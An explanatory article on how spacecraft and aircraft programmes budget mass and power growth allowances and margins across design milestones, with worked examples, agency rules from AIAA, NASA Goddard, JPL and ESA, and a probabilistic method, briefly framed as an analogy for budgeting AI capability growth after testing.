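# Mass and power growth allowances in spacecraft and aircraft development, and whether AI capability growth could be budgeted the same way

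## Why do vehicles gain weight during development, and what is a growth allowance?

Spacecraft and aircraft nearly always come out heavier than their designers first estimated. Heineman and Livingston (1976), of NASA's Johnson Space Center, wrote in *Mass Properties* that weight grows through the phases of every major programme, usually by between 5 and 50 percent, with low-risk aircraft near the bottom of that range and advanced spacecraft near the top. Demand for electrical power tends to grow too. Engineers plan for weight growth by adding a mass growth allowance to each item in the design. This allowance is the increase they expect between the latest drawing and the delivered hardware, and it shrinks as parts are built and can be weighed. The main American standard for the practice is *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics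 (AIAA). The second edition of the international standard (ISO, 2022) refers to it.

This practice is relevant to people who assess AI systems. After a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the developer or its users may give the model better tools, further training or more computation per answer, and it may then do things it could not do in the test. Like an early mass estimate, the test result can be accurate at the time but too low for what the model can do later.

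### Why estimates start low and rise

An early mass estimate is an incomplete list of parts. It includes the tanks, batteries and antennas, but the brackets, cables and fasteners are often missing or only guessed at, because nobody can draw them until the large units have fixed places. One student satellite team at this stage still had to find better masses for its fasteners and wires and check that its limit of 4.2 kg was right, according to its task list (UTAT, *Mechanical Fall 2025*, 2025). The problem is worst for wiring. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016), a study for the US National Reconnaissance Office, lists the growth allowances from the 2006 edition of the AIAA standard, and for hardware at the estimate stage the wiring harness gets twice as much as any other category.

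The weight estimate for even a single, well-understood part can be far too low. In March 1967 the Apollo programme decided to fit its spacecraft with a new hatch. Engineers first estimated the net increase at 185 kg, but the calculated figure was 558 kg. According to *Apollo spacecraft weight situation serious*, a short history of the episode, neither figure included the extra ballast, which doubled the weight required.

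Reusing old hardware limits weight growth less than one would hope. MacKenzie and Burgess looked at 181 satellite units that contractors had planned to reuse with no new design. The contractors modified most of them, and most of the modified units gained weight.

Vehicles also gain weight when analysis and testing reveal problems. A columnist at SpaceQ, a Canadian space news site, notes that a team must often settle the structure, power budget and launch configuration before detailed design and testing can start. Then the spacecraft runs hotter or colder than expected, or a component fails qualification testing, which checks whether it can survive launch and space. The team usually fixes such problems by adding something, such as a heater or a stiffener.

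Herbst (1968), in *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft*, explained why an aircraft's weight can rise during development even when the initial estimate of the total is right because the errors in individual parts cancel out. A part that the estimator made too light will not carry its specified load, so engineers discover it and strengthen it. A part that is too heavy still carries its load, so engineers find and lighten only some of these.

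Competition pushes the starting figure down further. Freaner, Bitten and colleagues (2008), in *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*, studied ten NASA missions and suggested that teams competing for selection underestimate mass, power and complexity. A competing team in effect sets its own requirements and develops just enough of a design to argue that it will fit the budget. MacKenzie and Burgess also found that, for the same share of new design, units on follow-on contracts awarded without competition grew less. They suggest that less aggressive bidding or more experience with similar hardware could explain this, but their data cannot separate the two.

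Finally, the customer may want something different. EO-1, an Earth-observing technology demonstrator, gained an instrument after the mission had begun. It was one of ten missions in the sample that Freaner and colleagues used. Nine of the ten scored higher on a complexity index at launch than at the start of preliminary design, and the tenth had its scope cut.

Each cause's contribution is hard to establish, partly because the records begin late. Heineman and Livingston could plot growth only from the point where a vehicle had a formal specification weight. They wrote that earlier growth had often been substantial, but programmes had not documented it well enough to plot.

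### Why weight is a hard limit

A rocket can lift only so much to a given orbit, and a satellite that exceeds its share cannot fly until someone cuts the excess mass or finds capacity for it. Limits apply even to a one-unit CubeSat, a satellite about 10 cm on a side, which may weigh at most 2 kg. A team that wants more must negotiate with the launch provider. The University of Hawaii's *General Arrangement and Design Drivers*, a teaching text, describes this as possible with "an immense amount of paperwork and persistence".

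Aircraft designers have more freedom at first, but any weight they add leads to more weight. *Wind Tunnel*, a Kitplanes column for people who build their own aircraft, describes how this happens. A pound of dead weight requires a stronger structure to support it, a larger wing to lift it, and heavier landing gear. The heavier aircraft also burns more fuel per hour, so it must carry more fuel to keep its range. The added structure and fuel then require further increases of their own.

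The total effect has a name, the mass growth factor: the rise in take-off mass for each kilogram added, once designers have resized the aircraft to restore its original payload and range. Scholz (2024), in *The Aircraft Mass Growth and Reduction Factor*, gives a compact formula for it:

growth factor = 1 / (1 − fuel fraction − empty fraction)

The two fractions are the shares of take-off mass that go to fuel and to the empty aircraft. If together they make up three quarters, adding 1 kg requires another 0.75 kg of aircraft and fuel, which in turn requires another 0.56 kg, and so on, for a total of 4 kg. Scholz's average factor for subsonic airliners is 4.2, and individual types range from 3.1 for the ATR 72, a short-range propeller aircraft, to 15.6 for Concorde. As the sum of the two fractions approaches 1, the factor goes to infinity, and no aircraft of any size can meet the requirement.

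Herbst could use this factor to calculate the excess weight that remains after an overestimate is corrected. If designers make a landing gear 100 kg too heavy on an aircraft with a growth factor of 4, they size the whole aircraft 400 kg too heavy. If they find the error late and take the 100 kg out of the gear, 300 kg of unneeded structure remains elsewhere.

Herbst used the same reasoning to warn that allowances can make aircraft heavier if designers keep adding past growth to the starting weight of the next, similar aircraft. Over successive projects, growth approaches zero, but the aircraft ends up with twice the excess weight of the first one because its designers sized it for weight it did not need. Herbst calculated this for one sample aircraft with an assumed spread of errors, so the result illustrates a mechanism and is not a measured rate. It is still a good reason to list the allowance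 on a separate line, where engineers can take it back.

### The milestones

Engineers use design reviews to mark when growth occurs. A contractor starts work at authority to proceed (ATP). GAO's *NASA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's yearly review of the agency's large projects, describes the NASA reviews that follow. At the system requirements review (SRR), NASA checks that the requirements and proposed approach fit the mission. By the preliminary design review (PDR), the team should have finished developing any new technology and have a preliminary design. NASA then sets the cost and schedule it will judge the project against. The critical design review (CDR) determines whether the design performs as expected and is stable enough to build. At the system integration review (SIR), the project shows it is ready for assembly and testing. The last milestone is launch or, for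 an aircraft, delivery.

The starting point is less clearly defined than the rest. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommends clarifying what ATP means in terms of NASA's own decision points. Until then, two programmes that report growth "since ATP" may be measuring from different stages of design.

The reviews matter because the same excess weight costs more to remove at each successive one. Apollo's managers called their weight limits a "technical budget". NASA's *Forecasts and Appraisals for Management Evaluation*, a manual from the mid-1960s, describes a manager whose figure is rising towards its limit. In month eight it is still below the limit, many people say the problem is under control, and the manager does nothing. In month nine it exceeds the limit, and fixing the problem now means scrapping or reworking hardware and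 qualifying it again. The Apollo office wanted managers to compare the limit with a forecast for the delivery date instead of the current figure, which they had been using.

### Basic, predicted and allowable mass

A growth allowance is one way to record such a forecast. The stack below follows the layout in MacKenzie and Burgess, with invented round numbers for a satellite early in its design.

| Line | kg | What it stands for |
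|---|---|---|
| Basic mass | 1,000 | Current estimate from the latest design |
| + Mass growth allowance | 150 | Growth that engineers expect as the design matures |
| = Predicted mass | 1,150 | Expected mass at delivery |
| + Mass margin | 150 | Room for growth that nobody predicted |
| = Allowable mass | 1,300 | The limit against which the project counts its margin |
| + Customer reserve | 50 | Kept by the customer for new requirements |
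| = Mission limit | 1,350 | The most that can still do the mission |

Older documents call basic mass the "current best estimate," and many engineers still use that term. Each item, such as a battery or a wiring harness, has its own allowance, while the margin applies to the whole vehicle. The formulas in the US Air Force Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018) express both as percentages of basic mass, so this satellite has a 15 percent allowance and a 15 percent margin.

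The difference between the two shows when something grows. If the harness gains 40 kg as engineers route the cables, and they expected about that much, basic mass rises to 1,040 kg, the remaining allowance falls to 110 kg, and predicted mass stays at 1,150 kg. If the team then discovers a 60 kg radiator that it had left off the list, no allowance covers it. Predicted mass rises to at least 1,210 kg, and the margin drops from 150 kg to 90 kg or less. Engineers plan for steady growth in basic mass, but a rise in predicted mass is bad news because it reduces the margin.

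Whether a part counts as forgotten depends on how carefully the team estimated its basic mass. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1811* (1991), a standard for space vehicles, defines current mass to include an estimate for details that nobody has designed yet. Brackets without drawings therefore belong in the basic mass, and a team that leaves them out will use up its allowance or margin on parts it could have foreseen.

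### Changes in scope and out of scope

MIL-STD-1811 also distinguishes in-scope from out-of-scope changes, which determines who is responsible for the growth. An in-scope change is one the contractor may make to meet the existing design requirements, such as thickening a panel that failed its load analysis. An out-of-scope change goes beyond the current contract, such as adding a second camera at the customer's request. Herbst had used the same division for aircraft in 1968 and limited his hypothesis to in-scope growth.

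Under the Air Force's definition, the growth allowance could cover both. The weight of out-of-scope changes that nobody had yet specified could be estimated only from experience on past programmes, and because these changes are so hard to predict, the customer could tell the contractor to leave them out of the allowance. Once a proposed change had definite content, its weight came from the proposal, but the change stayed out of scope until an official contract change authorised it.

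The US military cancelled the standard in August 1998 and pointed users to a handbook, according to the notice in EverySpec's *Mass Properties Control for Space Vehicles* (1998). Later definitions are narrower. The committee draft of ISO's *Space systems — Mass properties control* (2003) excludes configuration changes caused by major changes to the contract or requirements, and MacKenzie and Burgess assign out-of-scope changes to the customer reserve. This affects any comparison of allowances with historical growth, because a satellite that gains 40 percent in total may have gained a good part of it from customer requests that an allowance for in-scope growth is not meant to cover.

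### Uncertainty, factors of safety and cost reserves

A growth allowance is different from measurement uncertainty, and the Space and Missile Systems Center warns its contractors not to confuse the two. Uncertainty comes from estimating methods, scales and manufacturing tolerances, and it can be positive or negative, while an allowance is never negative. If ten units each have an independent uncertainty of 2 kg, their combined uncertainty is about 6.3 kg, the square root of the summed squares, because some errors offset others. Engineers add allowances directly, which makes sense if growth runs in one direction, so ten allowances of 2 kg total 20 kg.

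To apply a structural factor of safety, designers of a transport aircraft normally multiply the highest load they expect in service by 1.5 and make the structure strong enough to bear the result. The extra metal is part of the basic mass and stays on the aircraft for every flight, whereas the growth allowance should have fallen to zero by the time the finished vehicle is weighed.

Cost reserve, as GAO describes it, is money for costs that a project expects to incur but has not yet allocated to a specific part of the work. Mass and cost are connected because most cost models use mass or similar quantities as inputs, and Freaner and colleagues argue that low early mass figures lead directly to low early budgets. A project can spend cost reserve on making parts lighter, but it can't buy more lift from a rocket that is already at its limit, so it may have plenty of cost reserve and no mass margin.

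## How is a mass allowance calculated and run down as the design matures?

Engineers calculate a vehicle's growth allowance from the bottom up, by judging how much each item on the parts list is likely to grow and adding up the results. The AIAA standard introduced above, ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, sets out the method. It descends from US military documents, which *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, by Karpati, Hyde and colleagues, traces back to 1971. The group that wrote the standard voted in 2019 to keep it for another five years, according to SAWE's *standard available for public review* (2019), a notice from the Society of Allied Weight Engineers. The American National Standards Institute's web store lists the reaffirmed text as the most recent edition, and the two NASA rulebooks from 2025 discussed below still cite it.

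S-120A contains the requirements, and a companion document, SAWE RP A-3 (2016), which the society developed with AIAA, gives advice on how to meet them. The two use the same section numbers, so the advice on section 5.1.7 of the standard is in section 5.1.7 of the companion. Customers often write the standard into contracts, and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center recommended in 2020 that NASA require it in procurements and calls for mission proposals.

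### From parts list to predicted mass

Engineers first list every item and its basic mass, then grade how well they know each figure. The ISO committee draft has three grades. An estimated mass comes from sketches or layout drawings, a calculated mass from released drawings or a controlled computer model, and a measured mass from weighing the item or from a nearly identical part whose mass is already known. *Agile Weight Maturity*, a SAWE paper on aircraft, divides the same scale into five grades, from "Initial Estimate" to "Actual".

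Each item's percentage depends on its grade and hardware type. MacKenzie and Burgess list the 2006 edition's figures for estimated items: 25 percent for structures, batteries, thermal control and propulsion, 30 percent for solar arrays, and 60 percent for the wiring harness. An electronics box gets 30 percent if it weighs under 5 kg and 20 percent if it weighs over 15 kg. The allowance shrinks as the grade improves and reaches zero when engineers weigh the finished item.

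The table applies these figures to an invented satellite. The 10 percent for calculated items is an assumption.

| Item | Grade | Basic mass (kg) | Allowance (%) | Allowance (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Estimated | 240 | 25 | 60 |
| Wiring harness | Estimated | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Solar array | Estimated | 80 | 30 | 24 |
| Propulsion hardware | Calculated | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Electronics and instruments | Calculated | 200 | 10 | 20 |
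| Spare units from an earlier satellite | Measured | 220 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 16 | 160 |

Predicted mass is therefore 1,160 kg. If the allowable mass is 1,320 kg, the margin is 160 kg, or 16 percent of basic mass.

The harness makes up 6 percent of this satellite's basic mass but more than a fifth of its allowance. A flat 16 percent for every item would give the same total but hide where growth is likely. NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) require the engineer responsible for each item to set its allowance, rather than having it assigned from the top down. Laboratories that draft whole missions quickly are an exception. Karpati and colleagues describe one at Goddard that may apply allowances to whole subsystems, because a rapid design has too little detail to set them item by item.

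The allowance shrinks as items move up the grades. Suppose engineers finish routing the cables and the harness grows from 60 kg to 85 kg. Its drawings are now released, so its allowance drops from 60 percent (36 kg) to 10 percent (8.5 kg). The harness's predicted mass falls from 96 kg to 93.5 kg, so the satellite's margin hardly changes.

Regrading can also create margin on paper. If the team regrades the structure from estimated to calculated and its basic mass stays at 240 kg, its allowance falls from 60 kg to 24 kg and the satellite gains 36 kg of margin. The gain is real only if the drawings are complete. The Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space programmes, publishes a checklist for people who oversee contractors. One of the checks is that maturity assessments support the allowances at ATP, PDR, CDR and the review before shipping.

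The zero allowance for spare units is optimistic too. MacKenzie and Burgess found that contractors modified most of the units they had planned to reuse unchanged. The European Space Agency's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012), which sets rules for early mission studies, requires at least 5 percent even for an off-the-shelf item, 10 percent for an item that needs minor modification, and 20 percent for one that is new or needs major redesign.

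Some organisations run the allowance down by date instead. MacKenzie and Burgess describe a method at the National Reconnaissance Office that estimates total growth from the share of new design at contract award, then reduces the remaining growth as time passes. *Agile Weight Maturity* criticises time-based schedules for aircraft because structures and subsystems mature at different rates. A wing with late drawings would lose its allowance on the same day as a wing with finished drawings. But a time-based schedule does prevent an optimistic engineer from reducing the allowance early by overrating a design's maturity.

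### How much should be left at each milestone

A project also needs to know whether its remaining allowance and margin are large enough for the stage it has reached. The Space and Missile Systems Center's 2018 version of the standard includes a table of recommended values, all given as percentages of basic mass.

| Milestone | Allowance, green | Margin, green | Sum, green | Sum, yellow | Sum, red |
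|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP | above 15 | above 15 | above 30 | above 19, up to 30 | 19 or less |
| PDR | above 12 | above 9 | above 21 | above 13, up to 21 | 13 or less |
| CDR | above 7 | above 5 | above 12 | above 7, up to 12 | 7 or less |
| Released design | above 3 | above 2 | above 5 | above 3, up to 5 | 3 or less |
| Final | 0 | above 1 | above 1 | – | – |

At ATP, an allowance of 9 percent or less is rated red, as a risk. Few drawings are finished at that point, so an allowance that small is more likely to come from generous grading of the design's maturity than from an unusually advanced design.

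The sum of allowance and margin is harder to distort because it equals allowable mass minus basic mass. Regrading an item moves kilograms between allowance and margin without changing their sum.

The Space and Missile Systems Center accepts about half as much margin when unchanged heritage hardware makes up more than half of the design's mass: 8 percent at ATP, 5 percent at PDR and 3 percent at CDR.

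Two NASA centres, Goddard and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), set limits only on the margin and leave the item allowances to the engineers. Both express margin as a percentage of basic mass. JPL's current rules are in *JPL Design Principles* (2025).

| Milestone | Goddard (2025) | JPL (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to and at SRR | above 15 | – |
| Start of preliminary design (Phase B) | – | at least 23 |
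| PDR | above 10 | at least 12 |
| CDR | above 5 | at least 5 |
| SIR | above 2 | at least 2 |
| Launch | 0 | at least 0 |

At Goddard, the required margin falls steadily between milestones, so a project halfway from PDR to CDR should hold about 7.5 percent. JPL sets no figure for the phases before preliminary design, but it expects projects to hold more than 23 percent during those phases because they will use some of the margin before the first check.

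ESA's rules for early studies add a system margin of 20 percent on top of the item allowances. For a satellite with 1,000 kg of entirely new equipment, the item allowances bring the total to 1,200 kg and the system margin brings it to 1,440 kg. That is 44 percent above basic mass, compared with the 30 percent that the Air Force table requires for green at ATP, but the ESA figure applies to an earlier stage, when engineers know less.

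These percentages cover dry mass, meaning the vehicle without its usable propellant. Propellant must be budgeted separately because a heavier spacecraft needs more of it for the same manoeuvres. JPL requires enough propellant to carry out the mission even if the spacecraft grows to its full allowable mass.

### One satellite, graded by both rules

The next table follows the invented satellite to its final weighing. Its allowable mass stays at 1,320 kg throughout.

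| | ATP | PDR | CDR | Final weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mass (kg) | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,180 | 1,300 |
| Allowance (kg) | 160 (16%) | 143 (13%) | 94 (8%) | 0 |
| Predicted mass (kg) | 1,160 | 1,243 | 1,274 | 1,300 |
| Margin (kg) | 160 (16%) | 77 (7.0%) | 46 (3.9%) | 20 (1.5%) |
| Allowance plus margin | 32% | 20% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| Air Force grade: allowance | Green | Green | Green | Green |
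| Air Force grade: margin | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Air Force grade: sum | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Goddard (2025) | Meets | Falls short | Falls short | Meets |

Basic mass grew by 300 kg. The allowance at ATP covered 160 kg of that growth, and the other 140 kg came out of the margin. The allowance is still green at every step, because the grade depends only on whether the team is holding a normal amount for the stage, not on whether the earlier allowance was large enough. Predicted mass had already risen by 83 kg at PDR, which shows that the earlier allowance was too small.

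The satellite flies with 20 kg to spare, despite missing Goddard's limit at two reviews. A missed limit therefore shows that a project is using its margin faster than planned, but some projects that miss one will still finish under their allowable mass. JPL's rules would give the same results at PDR, CDR and launch. The satellite would also fail them at ATP if ATP fell at the start of Phase B, because it has a 16 percent margin and would need 23 percent.

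The example also shows a weakness of grading the margin alone. If the engineers had set the allowance at PDR to 9 percent instead of 13, predicted mass would be 1,199 kg and the margin 11 percent, enough to meet Goddard's requirement even though the satellite had not changed. Under the Air Force table, the sum of allowance and margin would still be 20 percent and yellow, and the allowance would turn yellow as well.

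### Did NASA loosen its rules?

The 2016 edition of the same NASA Goddard Space Flight Center rules required a dry mass margin above 20 percent at the end of Phase A (concept development), 15 percent at the end of Phase B (preliminary design) and 10 percent at the end of Phase C (final design and fabrication). The 2025 figures of 15, 10 and 5 percent look like a cut of five points at each step.

Most of the difference comes from how the margin is calculated. The 2016 rule set a single percentage for "contingency plus reserve", which covered both the growth engineers expected and the growth nobody had predicted. It also divided by the available mass, which is larger than the basic mass and so gives a smaller percentage. At PDR the invented satellite has 220 kg between its basic mass and its limit, or 16.7 percent of the 1,320 kg available, and passes the 2016 rule. At CDR it has 140 kg, or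 10.6 percent, and passes again. It fails the 2025 rule both times, so for this satellite the rule with the lower percentages is stricter.

A fairer comparison expresses both editions' figures as the sum of allowance and margin, divided by basic mass. The 2025 column in the table assumes a project holds just enough allowance to be green in the Air Force table.

| Stage | 2016 rule | 2025 rule with Air Force allowance |
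|---|---|---|
| End of Phase A / SRR | 25% | 30% |
| End of Phase B / PDR | 17.6% | 22% |
| Phase C, at CDR | 11.1% | 12% |

JPL made a similar change. According to its 2025 rules, the current margins plus reasonable growth allowances are roughly equivalent to the older margins, which were multiples of 5 percent.

A footnote in Goddard's 2016 table complicates this reading because it puts contingency for immature items inside the estimated mass, before the margin is calculated. A project that applied the footnote to every item would have had only 77 kg of margin at PDR, or 5.8 percent of the limit, against a required 15 percent. On that interpretation, the 2025 rule is a large reduction. The main text of the 2016 rule and its change log both count against that interpretation, and the log records that the revision removed "double bookkeeping". The footnote probably made the old rule somewhat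 stricter for projects with a lot of new technology.

The requirement for late development may also have loosened. Read literally, the 2016 table required 10 percent at the end of Phase C, when integration begins, while the 2025 rule requires only 2 percent plus whatever allowance is left by then. However, under the 2016 edition, reviewers were to check the Phase C figure at CDR, which comes earlier.

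Enforcement has changed more clearly. In 2016 the rules were requirements, and a project that missed one needed a waiver unless Goddard had approved an exception in advance. In the 2025 edition they are design guidelines and most of the waiver process is gone, although the mass rule still includes the wording that projects "shall" meet the margins.

To avoid such confusion, JPL advises engineers to state the formula whenever they quote a margin. Goddard now tells projects not to use the words "reserve" and "contingency" for mass margins.

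### What a project must do when it falls short

At PDR, the invented satellite needs a margin of more than 110 kg to meet Goddard's requirement and has 77 kg. The project could find another 33 kg of launch capacity or cut about 27 kg of basic mass. The cut can be smaller than the shortfall because each kilogram removed also removes its 13 percent allowance and slightly lowers the required margin. By CDR, the necessary cut is only about 12 kg, but engineers would have to make it in a more finished design.

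If a project's mass margin falls short, the next step depends on whose rules apply. At Goddard, the engineer with technical authority over the project explains why it departs from the guideline and assesses the added risk, and the project reports this at its major reviews. At JPL, a project that can show how it will comply by the next milestone reports the shortfall before the review and goes through the plan with the review board. Otherwise it needs a waiver, with a technical justification and approval from as many as nine officials, including the laboratory's chief engineer. For NASA's most risk-tolerant class of missions, JPL's mass margins are guidance only.

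The ISO draft calls for a rigorous mass reduction programme when the margin is insufficient. It recommends a margin of at least 10 percent for a new vehicle and 5 percent for an existing product line with a new payload, and notes that government programmes have historically warranted 15 percent or more. Because mass reduction can be costly, the draft also says programme offices should set aside money for it.

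A subsystem can exceed its planned mass while the vehicle is still within its limit, so projects give each subsystem a not-to-exceed mass. When a subsystem's predicted mass passes that figure, its engineers can lighten it, or the project can reallocate mass from a subsystem that has some to spare. Goddard keeps the margin for unforeseen problems at mission level instead of giving each subsystem its own, because one shared margin can be smaller than the separate margins combined.

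### Threats, opportunities and the mass control board

Engineers keep a list of threats, which are specific changes that might add mass but are too uncertain to include in the basic mass. For example, a team might have to stiffen an antenna because of test results. The list gives the mass and probability of each threat. It also includes opportunities, which are possible mass savings. Karpati and colleagues write that opportunities come true less often than threats. When a threat comes true, engineers take it off the list and add its mass to the basic mass.

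Suppose that the invented satellite has this list at PDR:

| Possible change | Mass (kg) | Probability | Weighted mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffer antenna | +40 | 50% | +20 |
| Extra radiation shielding | +30 | 20% | +6 |
| Lighter battery | −20 | 25% | −5 |
| Total | | | +21 |

Adding the weighted total to the predicted mass gives a forecast of 1,264 kg and cuts the margin from 77 kg to 56 kg. The individual entries matter too, because the antenna is unlikely to gain exactly its weighted 20 kg. If both threats came true and the lighter battery did not work out, the satellite would have 7 kg left. Engineers must also avoid double counting, so stiffening does not belong on the list if the antenna's growth allowance already covers it.

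*Mass Properties for Space Systems Standards Development* (Beech, 2013) recommends showing the history of basic and predicted mass, the forecast that includes threats and opportunities, and the share of mass in each maturity grade side by side, preferably on one sheet. A reader can then see, for instance, that a satellite has a comfortable margin but its mass is still mostly estimated.

A mass properties control board reviews this information. According to The Aerospace Corporation, it should include the programme's chief engineer or a representative, the mechanical and electrical leads, a mass properties engineer and someone from the customer's side. The board audits the mass database, looks for unnecessary weight in the design, and considers the cost of each mass reduction. In the ISO draft, the board recommends changes, while Karpati and colleagues describe boards that formally set the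 mass allocations. They also describe reviewing mass threats together with the project's other risks, because fixing a risk often requires a design change that adds weight.

### Probabilities instead of flat percentages

The percentages in all these rules come from experience, and Karpati and colleagues write that there is no other known way to find the right balance. Too little margin leads to expensive changes late in the project, while too much can lead a team to use costly lightweight materials it did not need or give up performance it could have had.

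Their own evidence of excess comes from temperature margins, which also add mass. They compared predictions with readings from 209 sensors on seven Goddard missions and found that the hardware ran, on average, 16 °C cooler than the worst-case hot prediction. A 5 °C allowance at the hot end, only one of the margins behind such designs, added 0.3 to 0.7 kg of radiator for every 100 watts of heat, not counting the radiator's supporting structure. Like the metal added by a structural factor of safety, this extra radiator mass is counted in the basic mass, not in the mass allowance or mass margin.

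A probabilistic method replaces each fixed percentage with a range of possible growth. Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, argued for this kind of approach for space instruments, to improve estimates of their cost and cost risk. More recently, *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (Charoenboonvivat, 2025) applied it to a nuclear reactor that would supply 40 kilowatts of electricity on the Moon or Mars. NASA's existing estimates for this reactor system add a flat 20 percent to everything.

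Charoenboonvivat first gave each subsystem a score between 0 and 1, based on two NASA scales that run from 1 to 9. Technology readiness level (TRL) measures how proven a component is, and 9 means that it has flown successfully. The other scale, AD2, measures how hard the remaining development will be. For a subsystem with *n* components:

score = sum over components of [(9 − TRL) + AD2] / 18*n*

A component with a TRL of 5 and an AD2 of 3 would score (4 + 3) / 18, or 0.39. Under this method, the score is the average growth to expect, so the reactor core, which scored 0.361, should grow by about 36 percent.

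The next step turns each average into a range. Charoenboonvivat used a beta distribution, a curve confined between 0 and 1, so growth is never negative and never exceeds 100 percent. Two numbers set the curve's shape: α, which was 10 for every subsystem, and α(1 − score)/score, which makes the curve's average equal to the score. A computer then drew a random growth figure for each subsystem, added up the masses, and repeated this 10,000 times.

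The reactor has two designs, which use different engines to turn heat into electricity. For the Brayton design, the flat 20 percent allowance gives a mass of 7,502 kg, while the simulation gives an average of 8,825 kg with a standard deviation of 262 kg. For the Stirling design, the flat allowance gives 6,820 kg, and the simulation gives an average of 7,775 kg with a standard deviation of 214 kg. The simulated averages are about 41 percent (Brayton) and 37 percent (Stirling) above the masses before any allowance.

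Unlike a flat allowance, the simulation lets planners choose how much risk to accept. In it, the Brayton system had a 28 percent chance of exceeding its average mass by more than 150 kg. If a lander's designers wanted only a 10 percent chance that the reactor would be too heavy, they would plan for about 9,160 kg.

But these results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The higher averages follow directly from the decision to treat a score of 0.36 as 36 percent growth, so they do not show that 20 percent is too little. Charoenboonvivat cites historical trends for the general direction of the link between score and growth but did not fit it to growth data. The spread depends on the choice of α. The standard deviation for the Brayton design is 540 kg when α is 2 and 82 kg when α is 100, while the average barely changes.

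The method also assumes that subsystems grow independently, so a heavy shield and a light radiator partly cancel out. Charoenboonvivat points out that this is unrealistic because a change in the power conversion system can change the size of the radiator. If all the subsystems grew and shrank together, the standard deviation for the Brayton design would be about 590 kg instead of 262 kg. The paper calls its framework preliminary and says the probabilities are not meant for decisions.

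Charoenboonvivat suggests using records of past growth to shape the curves. Karajeh (2020), in *Use of Mass Growth Allowance to Dynamically Manage Mass Risk*, also uses data from past spacecraft, to set upper and lower bounds that move as a project advances. Both approaches need histories that few organisations have kept in a usable form. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center has begun a shared database of basic, predicted and allowable mass, recorded monthly or quarterly, for Apollo, the Space Launch System rocket, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the Juno mission to Jupiter. It expected that a follow-on effort could obtain data for about 40 more spacecraft.

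## How is power budgeted, and what if demand keeps growing in service?

Engineers budget power much as they budget mass, with growth allowances and a margin, but both demand and supply change in service. A satellite has the same dry mass whether its radar is on or off, while its power demand depends on its operating mode. Its power supply also falls over time, because radiation damages solar cells and batteries hold less charge as they age.

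Power growth causes mass growth. A higher load needs a larger solar array and battery, and a larger radiator because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. If an array produces 50 W per kilogram, another 100 W adds 2 kg to its basic mass. With the 30 percent allowance for an array whose mass is still an estimate, the predicted mass rises by 2.6 kg.

### Operating modes and ageing

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has its projects identify the situations that strain the power system most and budget for those. These can include launch, cruise, science operations and safe mode, the minimal state a spacecraft enters after a fault. The budgets cover steady loads. Engineers size wiring and battery discharge limits for short peaks, but JPL adds no growth allowance or margin to peak figures because they are already worst cases.

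Power supply and demand must be compared at the same point in the mission. Suppose a satellite's array delivers 1,200 W at launch and loses 3 percent of its output each year. After six years it delivers 1,000 W. A 750 W load leaves 450 W to spare at launch but only 250 W after six years. The load can change with age too, for instance when surface coatings degrade and the spacecraft's temperature shifts. JPL counts all of this ageing in the end-of-life estimate, not in the growth allowance, which covers only changes to the design.

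### The schedule for power margins

NASA Goddard Space Flight Center measures power margin against end-of-life capacity and sets a minimum for each project phase. Pre-Phase A is for early studies, Phases A to C take the design from concept to fabrication, and Phase D covers assembly, testing and launch.

Goddard's formula is:

power margin = (available power − estimated power) / available power

Because the formula divides by available power, the percentage understates how far the estimate can grow. With 1,000 W available and 750 W estimated, the margin is 25 percent, but the load can rise by a third (1,000 / 750 = 1.33). In general, a margin *m* lets the load grow by *m* / (1 − *m*). The table applies this conversion to Goddard's figures to compare them with JPL's, which are percentages of the basic load.

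| Point in the project | Goddard margin | Growth it leaves room for | JPL margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Pre-Phase A | above 25% | 33% | – |
| End of Phase A | above 20% | 25% | at least 25% |
| End of Phase B (PDR) | above 15% | 18% | at least 15% |
| CDR | – | – | at least 12% |
| End of Phase C (SIR) | above 10% | 11% | at least 10% |
| Launch | above 5% | 5% | at least 10% |

Both centres let the mass margin fall to zero at launch but still require a power margin. Nobody adds dry mass to a spacecraft in flight, but operators may have to run it in ways they did not plan. Goddard keeps its 5 percent margin for critical, cruise and safe modes and for uncertainties in flight operations.

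JPL exempts the power that electric thrusters use. A spacecraft with these thrusters can often respond to a power shortage by thrusting less or coasting longer, so the project sets its own margin with help from specialists.

### Does the estimate already include an allowance?

The Goddard and JPL columns look similar, but JPL's margin comes on top of a growth allowance. JPL engineers also subtract an allowance from the supply, because their early estimates of array output may be too high. The next table shows an invented satellite at the end of Phase A.

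| Line | Watts |
|---|---|
| Basic load | 700 |
| + Losses in conversion and cables | 35 |
| + Growth allowance | 70 |
| = Predicted load | 805 |
| Basic supply at end of life | 1,050 |
| − Reduction allowance | 50 |
| = Predicted supply | 1,000 |
| Margin (1,000 − 805) | 195 |

JPL divides the 195 W by the basic load and gets 27.9 percent. The AIAA's power standard, S-122-2007, divides by the predicted load, which gives 24.2 percent. JPL acknowledges that its method is inconsistent with the standard and accepts this so that its power and mass rules match. Goddard's formula divides by the available power, 1,000 W, which gives 19.5 percent. The satellite therefore meets JPL's 25 percent requirement but narrowly misses Goddard's 20 percent requirement.

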